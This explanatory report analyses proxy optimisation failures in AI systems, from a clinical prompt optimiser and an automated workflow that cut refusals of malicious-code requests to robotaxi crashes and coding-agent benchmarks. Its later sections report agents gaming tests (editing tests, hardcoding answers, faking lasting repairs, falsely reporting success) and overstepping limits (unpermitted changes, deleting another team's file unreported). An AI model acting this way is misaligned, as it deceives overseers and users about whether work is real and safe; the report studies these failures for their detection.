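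Other researchers have tried different repairs on the same glucose task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses feedback to correct the proxy itself. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains for the worst case among the rewards that could have the observed correlation.

### A prompt optimiser that missed every case

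Optimisation can also change a component's written instructions. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) tested Pythia, a system that rewrites its own prompts. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads a clinical note and decides whether the patient has a given symptom. Other agents, running on the same model, explain the mistakes and write a new prompt.

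Pythia has a target for sensitivity and another for specificity, the share of notes without the symptom that it correctly leaves unflagged. It works on whichever target it has not met, and on sensitivity first if it has met neither. If a new prompt has a lower F1 score than the previous one, Pythia goes back to the previous prompt and treats the failed one as an example to avoid. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

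F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of cases found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of cases missed.

The researchers had 400 notes that clinicians had labelled for three symptoms. They used 200 to develop the prompts and 200 to validate them. Pythia started with only the name of each symptom and ran for seven iterations.

| Symptom | Share of notes | Validation F1, iteration 1 | Validation F1, iteration 7 | Change | Best iteration in hindsight |
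|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog after Covid-19 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | −64% | 2 (F1 0.44) |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | −17% | 1 (F1 0.72) |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | −45% | 6 (F1 0.76) |

The brain-fog prompts swung between finding every case in the validation notes and finding none. At iterations 3 and 6, Pythia had 95 to 97% accuracy but zero sensitivity. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would have thought the tool was excellent.

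But 3% of 200 notes is only about six patients. A comparison method in the paper that flagged every note had an F1 of 0.058, which confirms the count, since six cases among 200 notes would give that score. A program that always answers "no" would be 97% accurate. Each patient accounts for 17 percentage points of sensitivity, so the large swings reflect only a few patients. They are still real changes on the same notes, but six cases are too few to predict how a prompt would perform in a hospital.

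F1 is hard to interpret with so few cases. A prompt could score 0.25 because Pythia flagged two notes and found only one of the six patients, or because it flagged 42 notes and found all six, leaving staff with 36 false alarms to check.

Cagan and colleagues claim that performance fell more for rarer symptoms. Brain fog fits this pattern, but shortness of breath was the most common symptom and its performance fell much more than that of chest pain. The size of the loss also depends on when the experiment stopped. The F1 for shortness of breath was 0.76 at iteration 6 and 0.41 at iteration 7, so an experiment that stopped at iteration 6 would have reported a slight improvement for that symptom.

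High accuracy with no cases found is also weak evidence of reward hacking, because Pythia was not optimising for accuracy. Sensitivity was one of its targets, and the prompt scored zero on it. The result mainly shows that an unstable process can produce a useless prompt, and that a buyer who relies on accuracy would not notice the failure.

An attempted fix came closer to a proxy optimisation failure. The researchers added a guiding agent, which told Pythia to try another direction whenever performance stopped improving. For brain fog, the resulting prompt had the highest F1 on the development notes, 0.47, but an F1 of 0.00 on the validation notes. A developer who selected prompts by development score would have chosen it over the iteration 1 prompt, which scored 0.25 in validation. The guiding agent had probably helped Pythia fit the few positive development notes more closely. Performance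 did not drop in this way for shortness of breath, where F1 was 0.70 in development and 0.75 in validation.

The other repair was a selector agent, which let all seven iterations finish and then picked the prompt with the highest F1 on the development notes. Cagan and colleagues conclude that choosing a prompt afterwards is safer than intervening during optimisation. The selector avoided the worst prompts, but it chose iteration 1 for all three symptoms. It therefore discarded everything the later rounds produced, including the brain-fog prompt from iteration 2 that would have scored 0.44.

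The researchers suggest that the selector worked because Pythia wrote its prompts without knowing the selection criterion. This is doubtful, since Pythia already used development F1 to decide when to return to an earlier prompt. A simpler explanation is that the first prompts had the least opportunity to fit quirks of the development notes.

### A coding workflow that refused less

In Pythia's case, the optimiser and the researchers were measuring the same task, but an optimiser can also damage a safeguard unrelated to the task it is scored on. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) showed this with AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise calls to a language model. AFlow writes each workflow as code, tests it and uses the results to decide which changes to try next.

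Shao and colleagues began with a single step in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered a programming question. AFlow then ran for 20 iterations to improve the score on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They took the workflow that did best on the HumanEval test and gave it 160 requests for malicious code, which a safe system should refuse.

| Workflow | Requests refused | Harmful requests fulfilled |
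|---|---|---|
| Original single step | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| After optimisation | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| After optimisation, with a safety instruction | 13.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow had the model make three independent attempts at each problem, and a final step chose among them. This is a sensible way to write code, because one attempt may succeed where another fails. The underlying model had not changed, and an engineer reviewing the workflow would have seen nothing that looked dangerous, such as an instruction to ignore safety.

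The problem came from the final step, which tended to select the more detailed answer. Detail often indicates a good answer to a programming problem, but a refusal contains no code. If two attempts are refusals and the other complies, a step that selects for detail will select the compliant one.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the final step always prefers an answer to a refusal. The workflow then refuses only if all three attempts do, which happens with probability

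0.363³ ≈ 0.048.

That is 4.8%, close to the 5.6% that the researchers observed. The match may be partly luck. The model ran with little randomness, so its three attempts at a request were probably similar, and other details of the new workflow may have made the model less likely to refuse.

The same three attempts could in principle make the system safer if the final step refused whenever any attempt did. Under the same assumptions, the workflow would then refuse about 74% of requests, twice as many as the original. Shao and colleagues added an instruction to pay attention to safety when combining the answers, but the refusal rate recovered only to 13.1%. A fixed rule to refuse whenever any attempt does might work better, though it would also block harmless requests that one attempt had wrongly refused.

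This experiment fits the definition of a proxy optimisation failure well if refusing harmful requests is part of the workflow's safety purpose. But the original system already fulfilled more than half of the requests. The researchers report results for only one model and one optimised workflow. They measured refusals only before and after the 20 iterations, so their figures don't show whether refusals fell steadily or all at once when AFlow introduced the three attempts.

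### Gradual and sudden losses

Shao and colleagues did follow safety over time in two other experiments, with different results. In one, models trained for 200 steps on programming tasks they had generated themselves. The researchers tested the models' responses to harmful requests every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, so regular checks could catch a loss like this early.

The other experiment tested a customer-service agent that remembered past conversations and the ratings it had received. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, but its safety had collapsed by round 60. In between, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, all without any retraining. Each check used only ten test questions, so the exact shape of the drop is uncertain, but the reason for it is clear from the logs.

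The researchers also tested seven leading models of the time on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They gave each model a record they had written of past actions and ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case, where the record favoured reassurance, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered comfort and suggested deep breathing to a person who had been shot. None of the models behaved unsafely in these cases without the record. Adding a note telling the models to use the record only for reference reduced the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%.

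Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible model and GPT-5 the least, although both were among the strongest available. General capability alone therefore does not predict how readily a model will exploit a proxy. This does not contradict Pan and colleagues, who varied capability while keeping the task and the faulty reward the same. The seven models came from several companies and differed in safety training as well as ability, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of capability.

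## Automated cars that held back or misapplied a safety action

AFlow weakened a safeguard while it searched for a better score. Engineers can also weaken one through the limits they build around an AI component. In an automated car, such a limit might be a delay before emergency braking or a rule for what to do after a collision. These limits have sensible purposes. For example, a car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag risks being hit from behind. But a limit that prevents one kind of accident can make another kind worse.

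### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, obtained the car's data, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software registered.

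| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
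| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a goal typical of its class. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and, with no way to measure her speed, treated her as a new, stationary object. Even when a classification lasted long enough to reveal her movement, the forecast was wrong, because the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it, and she was walking across.

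Discarding old positions has some logic, since a new classification may mean that the software had confused two objects. Uber's treatment of pedestrians is harder to defend, because its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks. By default, the software did not predict such crossings, and it could do so only if it had tracked the people continuously as pedestrians.

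### One second without braking

The software first planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds before impact this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a hazard that the car could avoid only by braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or by increasing its braking faster than 5 m/s³. The second figure is a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt.

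The emergency triggered "action suppression", a one-second pause in which the software did not brake. This gave it time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators that it wanted to stop false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. However, the car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

After the pause, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The pause began only when the braking needed already exceeded the limits, and a real hazard would normally be closer a second later. The design therefore withheld hard braking when a crash was most likely, even though a slower impact is less likely to kill. In Tempe, the pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

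A rough calculation separates the effects of these limits. When the pause began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from her. If it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, its deceleration after t seconds would have been 5t m/s², and it would have lost 2.5t² m/s of speed. It would have reached her after a little over 1.2 seconds, at about 35 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Both figures ignore the short delay before brakes respond.

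Removing the pause alone would therefore have made a fairly small difference, while also relaxing the jerk limit would have made a much larger one. The misclassifications mattered most, because even within Uber's original limits the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking a little over two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after it first detected the pedestrian.

### The missing backups

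The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber initially said, according to Just Auto, that emergency braking was off under computer control to reduce erratic behaviour. The final NTSB report attributes the one-second pause to concern about false alarms, but Uber and Volvo gave technical reasons for switching off the factory system. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

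Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. The factory braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom supports its findings. A standard XC90 at the same speed either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

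The operator was the remaining safeguard. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors.

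Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee rode in each car to take notes. Uber removed the second employee after a new tablet made note-taking easier, and could then run more test cars. Cameras inside the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. People are poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and the NTSB points out that they become more complacent as the machine improves. Uber's design therefore relied on the operator to respond in rare emergencies, when she was unlikely to be ready.

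Each of these choices removed some protection on the assumption that another layer would work. Most of them look reasonable on their own, since false alarms at speed are dangerous, two braking systems can conflict, and a trained driver should be able to stop a car. Formal hazard analysis is meant to catch how such choices combine.

After the crash, Uber removed the pause and let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. The company reported no increase in false alarms, which suggests it had given up more safety than a smooth ride required. This evidence is limited, though, because Uber had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

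### Cruise's move to the roadside

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. Then it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

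Cruise commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise filed Quinn Emanuel's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the findings of both investigations into one timeline.

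The front bumper of a GM Cruise robotaxi hit a woman at 18.6 mph, but the car's software registered a side impact. The car stopped 1.78 seconds later and began to pull over a twentieth of a second after that. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises Exponent's explanation that the car continued instead of making an emergency stop because its software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was.

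The car was pulling over to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman objects that the name is too strong, because the standard definition does not require the remaining risk to be as low as possible. Pulling over usually makes sense, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another collision or block an ambulance. Cruise's cars had already caused friction with the city by getting in the way of emergency crews. But when someone is under the car, any movement can injure them further.

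One of the car's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them after the collision. As the car dragged her, her body's resistance made one wheel slip. Another safeguard in the software treated the slip as a fault and stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car in this situation should at least have needed their approval before moving. A pause would therefore have helped in San Francisco, although it did harm in Tempe. A car at 43 mph travels 19 metres during a one-second wait, but a stationary car can usually wait with little harm while somebody checks the video.

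The fallback manoeuvre does not explain the first impact. According to Exponent, the car would have avoided the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car had also tracked her and the Nissan on paths consistent with a collision, but its software did not allow for that possibility.

### Poor design or proxy failure

The Tempe case shows how a proxy optimisation failure reduces protection. Uber had switched off a working safety system while its own software was in control, and the NTSB found that this software was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the system it replaced.

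There is little evidence that pausing before braking raised a score. The obvious candidate for the component metric M is the number of unnecessary hard stops, which the pause would tend to reduce. But the NTSB report does not describe a target for false alarms, or anyone adjusting the length of the pause to improve a score. The clearest sign that Uber was trying to raise a particular number is its use of one operator per car, which allowed more cars on the road. The number of cars on the road measures the test programme's output, and the NTSB does not say that Uber judged the driving software by it.

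There is even less evidence of optimisation in the Cruise case. The software misread a collision and then applied a fixed rule. Neither commissioned investigation, as Koopman presents them, describes a search that kept changing the car's behaviour to get more roadside stops. "Stopped at the roadside" could be called a proxy for "safe" that failed in an unusual situation. But if every rule that failed this way counted as a proxy failure, the term would cover most engineering mistakes and no longer help anyone choose a repair.

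Uber's engineers also knew the trade-off they were making and said the operator would handle its risks. The main faults were then the company's supervision of operators and software that could not recognise a pedestrian, both ordinary failures.

I would not treat the silence about metrics as proof that none existed, however strong these objections are.

The Quinn Emanuel report did not cover the safety of Cruise's cars, and Koopman notes that both commissioned reports excluded safety engineering practices. Smith (2024) adds that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report omits General Motors' internal discussions. The NTSB investigated Uber's safety practices much more broadly, so the absence of a problem from its report is stronger evidence that the problem did not exist. On the available evidence, both accidents are mainly cases of poor design, but the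 Tempe accident comes closer to a proxy failure because Uber accepted less emergency braking in return for fewer false alarms.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

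According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software included a feature to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The feature had caused no known problem of this kind until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

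As in San Francisco, the car had already stopped, which was the safe action, and then a second rule, useful in other situations, made it move. This case fits the definition of a proxy optimisation failure better than the two accidents do, because an identifiable software change made the cars worse at a safety task. Waymo presumably expected the new prediction method to work better, but the recall report gives no test scores, so whether M rose is unknown.

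Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, after noticing that cars were passing stopped buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a correction that prioritises staying stopped over getting out of the way. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop running its cars while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo refused to suspend service and said its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

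Violations continued after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Koopman's proposal that a person approve a Cruise car's next movement therefore works only if that person sees the scene correctly.

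In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the 2025 correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding and that the total incident count is not public.

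The missing total matters because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while nearly a year passed between the correction and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the 50 weeks after them, most would have come after the correction, even though the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. School holidays and changes in the number of cars also complicate the comparison. The January incident had a different immediate cause, so the correction may have worked as intended and still left children at risk.

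In two other 2026 recalls, Waymo relied on limits outside the driving software while it prepared a permanent repair. In one, according to NHTSA, cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, so Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. In the other, cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, so Waymo restricted freeway driving, according to NHTSA. Such restrictions reduce service, but they do not depend on the software recognising the hazard.

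### Which safety figures measure harm

When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). This is the right kind of measure for S because it counts injuries and compares them with what might happen without the component. Its accuracy depends on whether the human drivers faced similar roads and conditions.

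Other published figures count events that may or may not lead to harm.

| Figure | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's pedestrian injury crashes compared with human drivers | Harm | Dangerous driving that has not yet injured anyone |
| Cruise's one pedestrian injury in over five million miles | Harm | The true rate, which a single event cannot establish |
| Illegal school-bus passes recorded by school districts | A stand-in | Passes that no camera or witness recorded |
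| Waymo's school-bus citations | A stand-in | Violations for which nobody issued a citation |
| Cruise's hard-braking incidents | A stand-in | Whether the braking was necessary |

Injury figures can take too long to reveal a new fault. Suppose one illegal pass in 10,000 ends with a car hitting a child. A hundred passes would then carry only a 1% chance of an injury, so the injury figures would almost certainly not change. Regulators are therefore right to count illegal passes, even though these are a proxy for injuries.

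Citations are a weaker proxy. The first known event in Waymo's recall report led to no citation, and the Austin district alone documented more violations than the 12 citations Waymo listed. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and some violations may have gone unpunished.

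In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The collision counts towards harm figures whether or not a human driver could have avoided it, but it has no known connection with the school-bus fault.

The number of hard-braking incidents is the most ambiguous measure. After a recall, NHTSA closed an earlier investigation into unexpected braking by Cruise's cars, citing company data that showed fewer hard-braking incidents following software updates. The decrease is an improvement if the cars stopped braking for harmless objects. But Uber's one-second pause could have produced the same decrease, so a regulator also needs to know how often the cars failed to brake when they should have.

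## Coding agents that can change what they are tested on

A coding agent is an AI model that writes and runs software. It can often change the tests people use to judge its work, unlike an automated car, which cannot change how a regulator counts its illegal passes.

In a typical workflow, a developer describes a bug or a new feature and the agent edits the code. Automated tests then run the new code and compare its results with the expected ones. If every test passes, the change can go into the live service, sometimes without anyone reading it. The safety purpose of the tests is to stop changes that would lose data, expose private records or bring the service down. The component metric is the share of tests that pass.

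Suppose a hospital's software calculates children's doses of a medicine at 15 mg per kilogram, and a test checks that a 20 kg child gets 300 mg. An agent's edit accidentally multiplies every dose by ten, and the test fails. The agent can correct the calculation, add an exception that returns 300 mg for any child of exactly 20 kg, or edit the test to expect 3,000 mg. The test passes in all three cases, but unless the agent corrects the calculation, a 21 kg child will get 3,150 mg instead of 315 mg.

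### Write access as a permission

An agent can edit a test only if it has permission to change the test files. Developers have good reasons to grant this permission, because new features need new tests and old tests become wrong when requirements change. If the hospital lowered the dose to 10 mg per kilogram, somebody would have to change the test that expects 300 mg. File permissions that allow that edit also allow one that hides an overdose.

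The same problem affects the settings that control which tests run, and the monitoring of a live service. An agent that can edit an alert for slow web pages can clear it by raising the limit, much as the agent in the chemical-plant example silenced its alarms.

Removing write access stops the agent from editing tests or altering alerts. The agent can still add the exception for 20 kg children, because that change is in the code it is supposed to edit.

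### Tasks that an honest agent has to fail

A disguised shortcut can be hard to tell from a real solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using coding tasks that an agent should not be able to pass honestly. It alters the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real bugs in large open-source projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, which uses short programming puzzles.

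Each task has two versions. In the one-off version, a single test expects a wrong answer, such as 5 where the written specification requires 4. In the conflicting version, the correct test stays and the wrong one is added, so passing requires both 4 and 5 for the same input. Agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass counts as cheating, so the ideal score is 0%.

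GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. The models cheated in four ways: they edited the tests, wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, redefined "equal" so that comparisons always succeeded, or kept a hidden record so that the same question could get different answers. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

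A pass on a one-off task could be an honest mistake. Developers' tests are sometimes a better record of what they want than a vague description, so an agent might reasonably conclude that the test is right. A pass on a conflicting task is harder to excuse, but it could still be honest. The researchers checked that the original repair and the unchanged code both failed the altered SWE-bench tests, but this does not prove that every honest solution fails. In one of their examples, one test requires an error message to name a missing attribute and another requires it to name the property that tried to access the attribute. A message containing both names would pass, and some developers would find it helpful. Such cases may inflate the 54% somewhat, but they do not excuse agents that edited tests after being told not to.

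### Programs that pass every visible test

An agent can also pass a test suite without tampering and still produce software that doesn't work. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked agents to build 30 complete systems, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could see tests that check each feature separately. The researchers kept back other tests that combine the same features, as real users would. They define the reward hacking gap as

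Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables and for grouping results. Each feature worked on its own, but the grouping code could not find columns that a join had produced.

Deliberate exploits were rare. In the clearest one, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex used an existing compiler to find the correct outputs for the visible test programs, then stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers in this table and scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones.

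An earlier candidate from the same run was a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out tests. The search program chose the table instead because its visible score was higher. If the held-out tests represent the protection that users need, this is a proxy optimisation failure, because the visible score M rose from 53% to 97% while the share of realistic programs that worked fell from 43% to zero.

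The gap is less convincing as a general measure of cheating, because an agent that isn't cheating will also do worse on harder tests. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, and each visible test needs one feature while each held-out test needs three. The agent passes 95% of the visible tests and 0.95³, or about 86%, of the held-out ones, which is a gap of nine points without any cheating. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap, including one like this, as reward hacking because the specification already requires the features to work together.

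The researchers' follow-up supports this reading. When they added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had evidently lacked a reason to make the features work together. The gap rose by 25 points for the compiler and barely changed on several other tasks, probably because the combinations were difficult to build. SpecBench therefore measures how far a passing test suite overstates the quality of the software, not how often agents cheat. A buyer needs to know the size of that overstatement whatever its cause.

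### Cheating beyond program code

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings. They count an action as specification gaming, also called reward hacking, if it scores highly but the developers or users did not intend it.

Two settings use programming problems with one incorrect test. In a third, the agent carries out tasks described in files, but one file is empty. The agent can tell from the instructions that any answer in the right format will pass the automatic check. It has cheated if it invents an answer without mentioning that the task was missing. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, summarised an article that did not exist.

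The other five settings do not involve code. A sales agent that is short of its quota can record invalid sales, and a customer-service agent can avoid sending angry customers the link for rating its work. The customer-service agent's score is the rate at which it withholds the link from angry customers minus the rate for friendly ones. If it withholds the link from 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones, its score is 20 percentage points.

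Every leading model the researchers tested cheated at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average cheating rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. The researchers concede that some tasks may be ambiguous, but in most settings at least one model rarely cheated, which suggests the intended behaviour was clear enough to follow.

### Repairs that did not last

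Companies also use agents to repair services while customers are using them. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) introduced faults into running copies of three business applications and gave agents an hour to fix each fault under simulated traffic. It tested ten models on 20 tasks, for a total of 3,000 runs.

A repair had to pass two sets of checks, both hidden from the agent. The outcome checks measured speed and errors for three minutes after the agent stopped. The safety checks restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again. They also confirmed that the agent had made only permitted changes and left protected data intact. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, passed 59% of its runs.

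In 782 of the 1,948 failures, the agent's change was in place when it declared the job finished but did not persist after a restart or the next trigger. An operator who inspected the setting then would have found nothing wrong. In 448 failures, some of which are also among the 782, the agent had changed something outside the permitted list.

An agent can make a temporary repair without intending to cheat. The researchers had four AI models read the records of the runs and look for exploits, meaning plans to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair. Knowingly substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting fix counted as an exploit. Among the 2,272 runs that all four judges scored, two Claude models found no exploits, Gemini 3.8 Flash found them in 1.0% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 3.2%. The judges differed far more on milder suspicions, with Claude Opus 5 flagging 15% of the runs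 as suspicious or worse and GPT-6 Astra flagging 68%.

Another experiment suggests that many false reports of success are honest mistakes. Fu and colleagues altered one task so that an outside process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent still reported success. Each time, it had tested the database only once, in the brief interval before the fault returned.

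### Current differences between models

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

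| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams share. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

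Results differ so much between the best and worst models that a company's choice of model clearly matters. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer's name is a poor guide to a model's result. A model with a low average can still have a weakness. One that cheated in one of five attempts at a single scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would average 0.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a scenario was ambiguous.

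### Why the rates are not comparable

| Test | What the researchers measure | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Passes on tasks with wrong tests | Some passes may have an honest explanation |
| SpecBench | Visible minus held-out pass rate | Ordinary mistakes also widen the gap |
| Eight settings | A different unintended action in each setting | Some tasks may be ambiguous |
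| Incident-Arena | AI judges' ratings of each run | The judges disagree |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Tampering, self-defeating shortcuts and crossed boundaries | Outsiders cannot inspect the scenarios |

Besides using different definitions, the evaluations differ in how often they give an agent a reason to cheat. Every ImpossibleBench task contains a wrong test. Suppose 2% of a company's real tasks contain one, and its agent cheats on half of those and on nothing else. The agent would cheat on 50% of tasks in a benchmark like ImpossibleBench but on only 1% of the company's tasks.

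Detecting these failures is also a problem. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses them. This gives a dependable count of how often the planted shortcuts are used, though an agent may find others.

### Training and ability

Training on problems with automatically checked answers appears to make cheating more common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. The training included mathematics and programming problems. The cheating rate rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% of its original value. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

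The researchers suggest that models may have learned to exploit faulty checks during training. But greater ability explains part of the rise, because some earlier models could not get far enough in the task with the empty file to cheat. The researchers had no access to the leading companies' training data, so they could not trace a particular model's behaviour to faulty rewards.

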